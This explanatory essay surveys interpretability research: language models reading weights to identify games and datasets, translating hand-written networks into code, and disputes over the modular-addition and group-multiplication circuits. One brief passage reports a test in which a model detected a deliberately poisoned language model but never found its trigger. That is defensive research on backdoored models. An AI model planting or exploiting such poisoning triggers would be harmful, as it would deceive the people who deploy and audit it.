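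Repeated runs matter too. Willison ran a copy of Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop, and it correctly named the three games it had finished at the time of writing. Pac-Man took about 46 minutes. In Goworek and colleagues' runs, the same model was right 15 times out of 33 on Breakout, 14 on Pac-Man and 9 on Pong. At those rates, a model given one attempt at each game would get all three right about one time in 19. Willison may have been lucky, or his settings may have suited the model better.

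### A picture in the first layer

Most of what the strongest models read seems to be in the first layer. Goedecke's heatmap shows the combined size of the 32 outgoing weights for each square and channel, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares.

The agent's channel alone is almost enough to identify the games. Breakout's paddle appears there as a horizontal line and Pong's as a vertical one. Pac-Man's player traces a maze, and Freeway's chicken leaves a vertical stripe in the centre. Goedecke thinks anyone could name at least three of the four from the heatmaps. When a Hacker News commenter disagreed, Goedecke replied that the commenter probably didn't know which games researchers tend to use for toy networks, which implies that part of the skill is knowing the likely answers.

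Astra had to produce the equivalent of this picture without a plotting program. It is evidently good at such tasks. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the colour values of a small picture as a plain list of numbers, without the picture's dimensions, and asked it to use tools only to read the file. Astra's best guess, correctly, was a playing card, "probably the Jack of Spades". It gave the same answer when they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94, so it hadn't simply tried a round number. The game prompts were easier in one respect, because they described the grid.

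### Three games that nobody had published

When a game is famous, it is hard to tell whether a language model has read its rules from the weights or just recognized the game. Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on their own version of Whac-A-Mole and on two games they designed. They kept the original grid, channels and prompt, and asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
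|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that patrols the bottom row and fires upwards | The goal is on the bottom row; the agent moves down and sideways through moving hazards; "up" does the same as doing nothing | The ship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole, where the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing" | Nine holes in a three-by-three pattern, some of them holding something dangerous | "Do nothing" hits the mole; Astra thought stepping on it was enough |
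| A shooter stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets above and below | The agent never leaves its row; in one run of three, "up" and "down" fire shots | A missed shot wraps around the board and can hit the agent |

Astra named Whac-A-Mole every time. An earlier network for the same game had trained for ten million steps instead of a billion, and it did not use three of the nine holes. Astra correctly listed the other six but described the game as a treasure hunt. So it read the layout from the weights and named the game by recognising the complete pattern.

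The other names were poor. Astra called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs, although its description was nearly right. In two runs on the shooter, Astra compared it to Asterix, another Atari game. In the third, it noticed that the agent never moved up or down, yet those two actions had strong, specialised weights. It concluded with 64% confidence that these actions fired at something. This is the best reasoning in the replication because it combines facts from both ends of the network.

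Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra recovers where things are but mostly misses how the game works, which is what someone checking a network for safety would need. Some of what Astra missed may not be in the weights, because a game-playing network only has to turn positions into moves. Its weights need not record who fired a bullet it dodges or what happens to a missed shot. But the weights did contain which action hits a mole, since the network has to choose that action at the right moment, and Astra got this wrong in every run.

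None of these tests required recovering the network's input-output rule, which would give its move on every possible board. Naming the game is much easier than recovering that rule.

### A network that turns back into code

Astra did far better on a network that it had written itself. Takehi and colleagues had asked it for the weights of a network that plays a miniature Breakout, in one reply and without tools. The result scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same design that they had trained for 500 million steps. (Goworek and colleagues suspect that the training was badly tuned.)

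Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's network to two solvers, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra in a fresh session, and asked each to translate it into Python. The solvers had the game's rules and source code and could use Python, but not to run the network or simulate the game. They finished in about six and four minutes, respectively. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

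The solvers also agreed on the mechanism. Two neurons in the first layer track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network doesn't use any information about the bricks. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights, so in this case the solvers recovered something close to a source program.

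Knowledge of Breakout can't explain the result. Goworek and colleagues repeated the exercise with networks by three other models. These networks scored 336, 14 and 1, and the translations matched them in every tested state too, including their mistakes. A solver relying only on knowledge of the game would have written a better player than the network that scored 1. The solvers also succeeded on Astra's network when the prompt told them nothing about the game, though this took more work.

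### Why written weights are easier

Astra's network is effectively a compiled network, because its author chose a strategy and then set the weights to carry it out. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 neurons in the first layer affect the output. A solver can delete the rest.

The remaining weights are large, with values up to 1,000 in the second layer, and this makes the neurons behave like switches. Suppose a neuron uses tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and that its input counts how many columns the ball will land to the right of the paddle:

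| Columns to the right | Weight of 200 | Weight of 3 | Weight of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.000 | −0.995 | −0.080 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.380 |

This neuron is invented, but 0.08 is the median weight in a network that Goworek and colleagues describe as normally trained. With a weight of 200, the neuron's output is the same wherever the ball lands to the right, so the line "if the ball lands to the right" replaces it exactly. With a weight of 0.08, the output depends on how far to the right the ball lands. A rule with only two cases loses that information, which later neurons may use.

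Opus 5.5's own Breakout network has decision neurons with intermediate weights of 3 and −3. Its translation is exact on boards that can occur in a real game, but not on impossible boards, where the inputs can leave a switch half on. Astra's switches are steep enough that its translations hold even for impossible inputs.

A trained network also uses nearly all its weights, so simplifying it introduces errors, as rounding did in ARC's 432-parameter network.

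This explanation is sound, but the experiments don't isolate it, because the solvers had Python for the written networks and Astra had no tools for the trained ones. Goworek and colleagues don't report asking the same solvers, with the same tools, to translate a trained game network. Huang and colleagues showed that some trained transformers can be translated into short programs, so such a test might have partly succeeded.

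Written networks are also limited to tasks that have a short program. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, Astra's attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and ordinary training gives 97%. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) set a similar task for Claude Fable 5.2, which could write code to set the weights but not fit them to data. The model resorted to hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning. Such networks are readable because each feature was designed, so they are little help in working out how to read features that come from training.

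### Right groups, wrong names

Games on a labelled grid are an unusually easy case. In Ahmed's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had to say what kind of images a classifier had been trained on, and the prompt labelled the input channels only as red, green and blue. The classifiers have about 125,000 weights and slide small filters over the image, so no weight corresponds to a particular pixel.

Ahmed changed one thing at a time to find out where the answers came from:

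| Change | What it isolates | Opus 5.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network | Whether class names come from the weights or from the remembered order | Right grouping, wrong names |
| Shuffle the values within each array | What the model guesses from the network's shape | CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence |
| Give the hidden layers unusual widths | Whether recognition needs a familiar design | CIFAR-10, with all ten classes correct |
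| Use satellite photographs | Whether the model can read an accurate network for a less famous dataset | Animal photographs, at 70% |
| Stop the satellite network after three training updates | Whether the network's accuracy matters | A vague guess at "scenes", at 30% |

CIFAR-10 normally puts its four vehicle classes at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and its six animal classes at outputs 2 through 7. In the last layer of Ahmed's network, seven hidden neurons have weights of one sign for the vehicles and the opposite sign for the animals. Opus 5.5 found this split both in the original order and after Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. However, it misnamed the renumbered outputs. It noted that the two it called "cat" and "dog" were oddly opposed, but did not raise the possibility that the labels had moved.

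In another session, the model accurately described the limits of its method. It wrote that it could tell from the weights which outputs form pairs, but that it relied on the standard order to tell a cat from a dog. The renumbering test confirms this. A solver that had followed the filters from pixels to outputs would not have needed the order.

The shuffled network is a less informative test here than it was with the games. Goworek and colleagues used the same prompt for several games, so a fixed guess could be right only at the chance rate. Ahmed shuffled one network, and the fixed guess happened to be correct. Opus 5.5 reported that the vehicle and animal groups were missing, and wrote that its answer rested partly on how common CIFAR-10 is. But it also claimed that the weights supported "colour natural images", based on a pattern that appears in three of the trained network's 16 filters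 and in two of the 16 after shuffling.

The satellite network was 99.57% accurate at sorting photographs into six kinds of land cover. Opus 5.5 correctly worked out that a feature it described as dark green pushed the network towards output 4. That output stands for trees, but the model called it "frog". It also called output 0 a bird, output 1 a cat and output 3 a dog. These labels match the order of the six animals in CIFAR-10, numbered from 0 (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse). So the model seems to have used the same remembered list, shortened to fit six outputs.

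Opus 5.5's arithmetic was often impressive. It worked out from the weights that one network had stopped after three updates. Part of the network keeps a running estimate of how much each feature varies. The estimate starts at 1, and each update multiplies it by 0.9 and adds a tenth of the latest measurement. If a feature hardly varies, the estimate after three updates is close to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, and Opus 5.5 recognised that number.

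The language model struggled with the middle layers of the networks. According to its reports, it read the first and last layers closely and sampled the rest. For one network that tells cats from dogs, it looked at 10 of the 78 hidden neurons and concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the image, which it took as a sign of heads and ears. Across all 78 neurons, the evidence peaks in the second row.

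Ahmed ran most of these tests once, with one model and without a second person to score the answers. The renumbering and shuffling tests also used a question that invited the model to name a well-known dataset. The tests are well designed but provide very little data, and they don't show what Astra would have done. They also don't show that Opus 5.5 could never trace such a network, since tracing 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader.

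### Ninety-nine percent, with outside help

As a next step, Ahmed suggests testing tracing directly by giving a language model the weights and one input and asking for the exact output. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) had already tried something close to this in *Weight Oracles*, using a language model they trained for the purpose.

Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, to predict a network's output from its weights and an input. Each network was a one-layer transformer with about 2,000 weights and had learned to sort four-token sequences into ten classes. They fed in the weights as lists of numbers converted to the language model's internal format, not as text. Each training step used a different network, so the language model had to learn a general procedure.

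The basic operation is the dot product, the multiply-and-add step that every neuron performs. The model's accuracy on it stayed around 10%, the level of chance, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%.

Chaining these operations was much harder. When Kabra and colleagues asked the model to calculate an entire MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%. As usual in a transformer, the block adds its result to its input, so the output still contains the input. A classifier that saw only the input was also right 45.1% of the time. The model had learned to predict the output from the input alone, without using the weights.

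Kabra and colleagues then had the language model do only the multiplications, in five separate passes, one for each set of weights. Ordinary code did everything in between, such as applying the neurons' activation function and adding the block's input back in. With this help, the system predicted the outputs of new networks with 99% accuracy.

That figure measures how well the language model multiplies, since the code supplies the structure of the computation. Kabra and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could learn to work on weights at all, since a computer can already multiply perfectly. Even a perfect simulation would not explain the network, because it gives one output at a time and no rule. The 45% limit applies to a small model working in a single pass. Astra and Opus 5.5 can write out intermediate steps at length before they answer, so they may be able to chain more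 operations than this model could, but nobody has measured how many.

### How much to make of it

Honnibal objects that Takehi and colleagues present two different techniques as one. The first is reading a list of numbers unaided, which is surprising but has so far worked only on tiny networks. The second is writing Python to analyse and edit a language model, which human engineers do every day. Takehi and colleagues' summary moves from the first to the second, so a reader could easily think Astra repaired Qwen just by looking at its weights.

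Astra found that Qwen often got stuck repeating itself, and weakened the direction in the weights responsible for this. The repair raised Qwen's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), from UC San Diego, shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established method that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. The repair was useful, but it depended on running the model and did not require reading it as a whole.

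Goedecke accepts that Astra's mental arithmetic is superhuman but argues that its research isn't, because a skilled person with a computer could do all of these tasks. This is clearly right for the game networks. Takehi and colleagues wrote that the models' abilities went "well past what we'd expect from humans", but that is true only if the humans don't have a plotting program.

Nanda, who co-wrote the paper whose method Astra used, gave a friendlier version of the same reading in a post that Goworek and colleagues cite, calling the work cool and Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". Astra's work on the copying heads fits this description best. It chose a suitable published method, applied it to networks it had not seen, and got an answer that others could check. A solver that can do this is useful even without special insight into weights.

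Goworek and colleagues similarly say that interpretability involves a lot of repetitive inspection, and that an agent could do much of it without being better than a person. They also tested deliberately poisoned language models. In all ten runs, Astra identified one that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described what the trigger did.

Later work has separated the two techniques more carefully. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, fixing and writing weights, isolates the solver, audits its computation and limits how many weights it may edit, so that the solver can't succeed by trial and error. The results support the claim that models can write working control networks from scratch, but models still lack the precision to repair a network without damaging something else.

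## Whether the famous toy results depended on knowing the answer

Language models sometimes named a famous dataset from memory instead of reading it from the weights. People who study networks also bring prior knowledge, and Casper set his challenges partly because he suspected that this knowledge explained much of his field's success. He calls the usual projects "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

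Casper made this complaint in the same series of posts as the challenges. Papers seldom explained how researchers had picked their tasks, so readers couldn't tell how many others the researchers had tried and dropped. Casper considers thinking up a hypothesis about the mechanism the hard part of the work, and the tasks had simple solutions that made this easy. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, so success on easily programmed tasks may not carry over.

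A commenter on Casper's retrospective defended toy problems, arguing that they are open to more people, take fewer resources to repeat, and isolate one part of the difficulty. The commenter added that new methods usually perform too badly at first to justify a large investment, and that researchers can discard the ones that don't scale. In reply, Casper pointed to his earlier posts, where he had argued that toy problems and hand-picked tasks helped make the field relatively unproductive. He also described his own two challenges as "completely toy".

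The commenter gives good reasons to use small problems, but they don't answer Casper's strongest point, which is about who picks the problems. Casper's own puzzles were also small, but the solvers had not chosen them.

"Knowing the answer" could mean any of four things:

- choosing a task that one expects to be able to explain
- knowing the mathematics that suggests a hypothesis
- choosing a network that learned the task cleanly
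- knowing the algorithm before looking at the weights

Modular addition, probably the best-known success on a toy network, is the best case for telling them apart. Casper himself thought this work was so thorough that it left little doubt about how the network worked.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but did not learn to answer the others until about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers at OpenAI had already reported this kind of delayed jump, which they called grokking.

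The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found treats each number as a rotation. Let P be the number at which the sums wrap around, and let w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding stores the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention heads and MLP then combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

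Finally, the logit for each possible answer c is the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies that the network uses. The cosine is highest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

A 12-hour clock makes a small example. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The formulas give:

- cosine: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sine: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

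The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is the correct answer to 9 + 5 on a clock. The logit is 1 for the answer 2 and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3.

With 113 numbers, one frequency leaves some wrong answers almost level with the right one. The main network therefore used five, and this is how they add up if each counts equally:

| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
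|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At a distance of 8, frequency 14 can hardly tell the wrong answer from the right one, but frequency 35 rules it out.

Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of five such waves explained 95% of the variation in the logits. When they used this sum in place of the real logits, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth. Removing the five frequencies made the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else improved it. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, gave similar results with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied.

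### What Nanda expected to find

Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he didn't know the algorithm in advance. He said he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he worked it out, then spent another week or two refining it. It seems obvious to him now, but he said it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the same algorithm independently, so he didn't think finding it took unique inspiration.

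The first clue came when a co-author, Tom Lieberum, noticed that the network's activations rise and fall at regular intervals as the input numbers increase. A Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves, is a natural tool for studying a repeating pattern. Applied to the embedding, a table of 113 rows, it showed spikes at just a few frequencies.

One detail surprised Nanda even after he had the outline. The algorithm has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), and attention is the obvious place for this because a head multiplies its attention proportions by the values it copies. In his original write-up, *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda says he was very surprised that the network also used its ReLUs. A ReLU can't multiply two inputs exactly, but it can come close enough:

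ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.70 cos(wa) + 0.70 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

The last term is the product the network needs. Nanda told this story from memory, but it fits the paper's contribution statement, which credits Lieberum with the pattern and Nanda with the algorithm.

Nanda knew the complete input-output rule, so this was at most the mildest form of blind challenge. In a later review of his own work, he wrote that he had "semi-accidentally" picked a problem on which interpretability was "unusually easy", because the network was small and the task clean. That supports Casper's complaint about ease, but not the suspicion that Nanda picked the task because he recognised its solution. He says he started the project on holiday because the puzzle of grokking fascinated him.

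The setup also made the network easier to analyse. Lieberum had found that the network would still grok without normalisation steps or biases, which removed two complications. Strong weight decay pushed unused weights almost to zero. Nanda's original training run lasted 50,000 passes through the data, but the network changed again at around 43,000, for reasons he didn't understand. He thought this change was not central and analysed a version from before it. The extra training runs from different random starts make it unlikely that the original network was a lucky pick, but every run used a recipe that produces grokking.

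Still, the explanation led to a discovery that nobody had built into the task. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier snapshots of the network and kept only the key frequencies. In these stripped-down versions, the loss began to fall well before the full network improved on unseen pairs. The circular algorithm had been forming gradually while the network still depended on memorised answers, so the improvement was less sudden than it looked.

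Later researchers did know the algorithm in advance. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) explicitly assumes that its transformers use trigonometric identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) follows Nanda and colleagues' analysis in studying an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. Nanda suggests that beginners take a similar approach to a subtraction network, by working out which algorithm it "should be using" and then looking for it. Such projects can confirm that an algorithm is common, but they are no more blind than Goldstein's analysis of Casper's number network.

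### Addition under other names

Networks also learn modular multiplication, but how readable their algorithm looks depends on the mathematics used to analyze it. A Fourier transform of their weights showed a jumble of frequencies instead of a few spikes, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces to the choice of transform. The jumble had made it seem that multiplication needed a different and less readable algorithm.

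The explanation depends on a fact about powers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The exponents repeat every six steps, so 9 counts as 3, and the power with exponent 3 is 6. This is correct, because 4 × 5 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition.

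If we list the tokens by exponent instead of by size, the embedding again consists of a few waves and the neurons fall into groups by frequency, because the network is adding on a circle.

Leaving zero aside, multiplication modulo a prime is modular addition with the tokens renamed. The renaming makes no difference to the network, because its tokens have no built-in order. But researchers analysed the weights in numerical order, so for a while they didn't recognise an algorithm that their field had already published. This was an accidental blind test of the mathematics. To recognise the algorithm, they needed to know both that the task was multiplication and which transform suits it.

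### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can agree that the network places numbers on a circle and still disagree about how it adds them. Zhong and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that there are two methods. In the "clock", which is Nanda's algorithm, the network combines two points on the circle into a third point at the sum of their angles. In the "pizza", it just adds the two points' coordinates.

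Here are four pairs that all add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock:

| a, b | Clock: position on the circle | Pizza: direction from the centre | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 4 o'clock | 2 o'clock | 1.73 |
| 0, 4 | 4 o'clock | 2 o'clock | 1 |
| 8, 8 | 4 o'clock | 8 o'clock | 2 |
| 5, 11 | 4 o'clock | none | 0 |

In the pizza, pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and later parts of the network can work out the answer from that line. The method fails when the two points are opposite, like 5 and 11, because they cancel out. It works badly when they are nearly opposite, so the network needs other frequencies to cover those pairs.

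Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary attention could learn the clock algorithm, while those with attention fixed to be uniform learned the pizza algorithm. They proposed measures to tell the two apart. One sign of the pizza algorithm was that the network's behaviour depended on how far apart a and b were.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they ran PCA on the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency, which should produce a circle for a clock and a filled disc for a pizza. Both networks produced a disc, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variation. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of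 the pizza. After comparing hundreds of circuits, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

If they are right, the most celebrated explanation in the field is wrong about a central step, despite all its evidence. This could happen because most of that evidence comes from the two ends of the network. The embedding contains waves in a and b, and the logits contain waves in a + b − c, or something very close. The clock and pizza methods both predict this, and both need the key frequencies, so removing those frequencies would make either method fail.

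The two methods differ in the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the neurons' activations and concluded that two attention heads were doing some of the multiplication. But they measured the neurons after the ReLU, and Nanda's own approximation shows that a ReLU creates products from a plain sum of waves, so finding products there doesn't show that attention made any of them. The circle and the frequencies have held up well, but the account of the middle step is in doubt.

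The newer analysis also has weaknesses. Its proof that rules out the clock assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this assumption on trained networks, but they first sorted the neurons with a Fourier transform, so they also knew what to look for.

Much the same team had offered a different way to settle the dispute seven months earlier. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Because 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to divide by, so the network uses looser groups. Each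 neuron responds to numbers that are neighbours on its own circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate.

These groups can be almost any size, so nearly any network built from single waves will fit the description. But the theory also predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, which could have proved false. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on a wide range of moduli. This is better evidence than another close fit, but it supports the general scheme and doesn't show much about how a network carries it out.

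### Rearranging five objects

A similar dispute began when researchers moved from addition to other operations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. Their main example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to output ab, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

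*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which studies the same task, trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and keeps the other 8,640 for testing. Every rearrangement in the test pairs also appears in training, but in different combinations, so the network has to learn how they combine.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm from representation theory, a branch of mathematics that stands in matrices for the members of a group. Multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The algorithm has three steps:

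1. The embedding turns a and b into matrices.
2. The MLP multiplies them, which gives the matrix for ab.
3. For each possible answer c, the network multiplies this by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal. The total is highest when c is ab.

For a rotation, the diagonal adds up to twice the cosine of the angle, so Nanda's algorithm is a special case.

The main S5 network used two sets of matrices. Each matrix in the first set is a single number, +1 or −1, depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The second set consists of four-by-four matrices whose diagonal adds up to one less than the number of objects left in place. With this second set, the network scores an answer by the number of objects it sends to the right place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2.

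These two sets explained nearly all of the embeddings and 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the four-by-four part of ab from the neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that depend only on a or only on b made no difference.

In this case, the hypothesis came more from mathematics than from long study of the weights. The acknowledgements credit Joe Benton and Sam Marks with a conversation at a party that started the project, and Marks with the core idea of the algorithm. It's unclear from the acknowledgements whether anyone had examined a trained S5 network by then.

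Chughtai and colleagues could not predict from the mathematics alone which representations a network would learn. They expected networks to prefer the simplest ones, but the networks often learned more complicated ones, and different random starts produced different sets.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, explains the same kind of network differently. Six rearrangements of four objects leave object 4 where it is. Combining any two of them gives one of the six, so they form a smaller group inside the group of all 24 rearrangements. Following each of the six with the same further rearrangement gives a coset, a set of six rearrangements that all send object 4 to the same place.

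The answer can also be computed from cosets, without matrices. If b moves object 4 to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3, then doing b and then a moves object 4 to place 3. Enough facts of this kind determine the whole answer. This example uses the simplest kind of coset, and a trained network may use others. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues trained their networks under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues and found circuits based on cosets, which refuted the claim that all such networks use the matrix algorithm.

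Much of the evidence that the network uses matrices would look the same if it used cosets. We could record a rearrangement as a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever an object goes to a place. One cell of that grid records whether the rearrangement sends object 4 to place 2. By a standard result, every cell is, apart from a constant, a combination of entries in the four-by-four matrices. An embedding that stored only coset membership could therefore score nearly 100% on Chughtai and colleagues' test for those matrices. Even the chain from place 2 to place 3 is one term in a product of two grids.

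The MLP should be a better place to tell the accounts apart, and the matrix account fitted less well there. In the neurons that handle the four-by-four matrices, 11.3% of the variation matched the matrix for ab, 76.7% matched the matrices for a or b alone, and 12.1% matched none of them. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying with ReLUs, and they showed that the network worked without it. This shows that the part they understood is enough to produce the answer, but not that the neurons produced that part by multiplying matrices.

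In 2024, Wu and colleagues tried to unify the two accounts and verify the result. "Refuted" may be too strong, given how much the accounts overlap. The matrices seem to describe well what information the network holds, but less well how its neurons use it.

The matrix account also covers modular multiplication, because the nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a group under multiplication. In principle, researchers could have used it to find the right transform in 2023, three years before *The Discrete-Log Clock*.

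### What a blind rerun would have to hide

Casper is right about most of the advantages he suspected, but the record doesn't show that Nanda knew his algorithm beforehand:

| Prior knowledge | Modular addition | Rearranging five objects |
|---|---|---|
| A convenient task | Yes, though Nanda chose it because of grokking | Yes, as an extension of modular addition |
| The relevant mathematics | Yes, once Lieberum had noticed the repeating pattern | Yes, from the start of the project |
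| A clean network | Yes, with a simplified design and a chosen stopping point | Largely, with a similar training recipe but several groups and random starts |
| The algorithm | No, by Nanda's account | Marks supplied the core idea, perhaps before anyone had looked at the weights |

An organiser could hide the task by giving the input and output tokens random names. The network would behave as before, but its weights would no longer show waves when the solver plotted them in order of the new names. A solver might still find the circle with PCA and recover the original order from it. Renaming wouldn't be enough if the solver could run the network freely, because a mathematician could recognise addition from the full table of answers. The organiser would have to restrict queries or accept that the challenge tests only whether the solver can find the mechanism.

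Somebody other than the solver should choose the operations, and some should have no neat algorithm, so that "there isn't one" is sometimes the right answer. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* offers some less familiar candidates. One is the commutator, a single product that undoes a, undoes b, then applies a and b again. The organiser should also decide in advance which training run and snapshot to hand over, and should include networks that only memorised their examples. Otherwise, the solver may never see the untidy networks.

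Modular addition is no longer suitable for a blind test, because anyone who has read about it can immediately look for numbers represented on a circle. Prior knowledge similarly helped when language models reproduced published circuits from memory and when Alex recognised MD5. A new operation would reduce this problem, though a solver may still recognise an old algorithm under new names.

Casper's number puzzle came fairly close to this design because its rule was new to the solvers. However, they had the full table of labels, just as the digit solvers had the clue picture.

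The clock and pizza algorithms suggest that, before running the decisive test, solvers should also name at least one rival mechanism and say which measurement would differ if the network used the rival instead.

An organiser could measure how much solvers' mathematical knowledge helps them, for example by giving the same renamed network to people who know group theory and people who don't, and comparing what they find.
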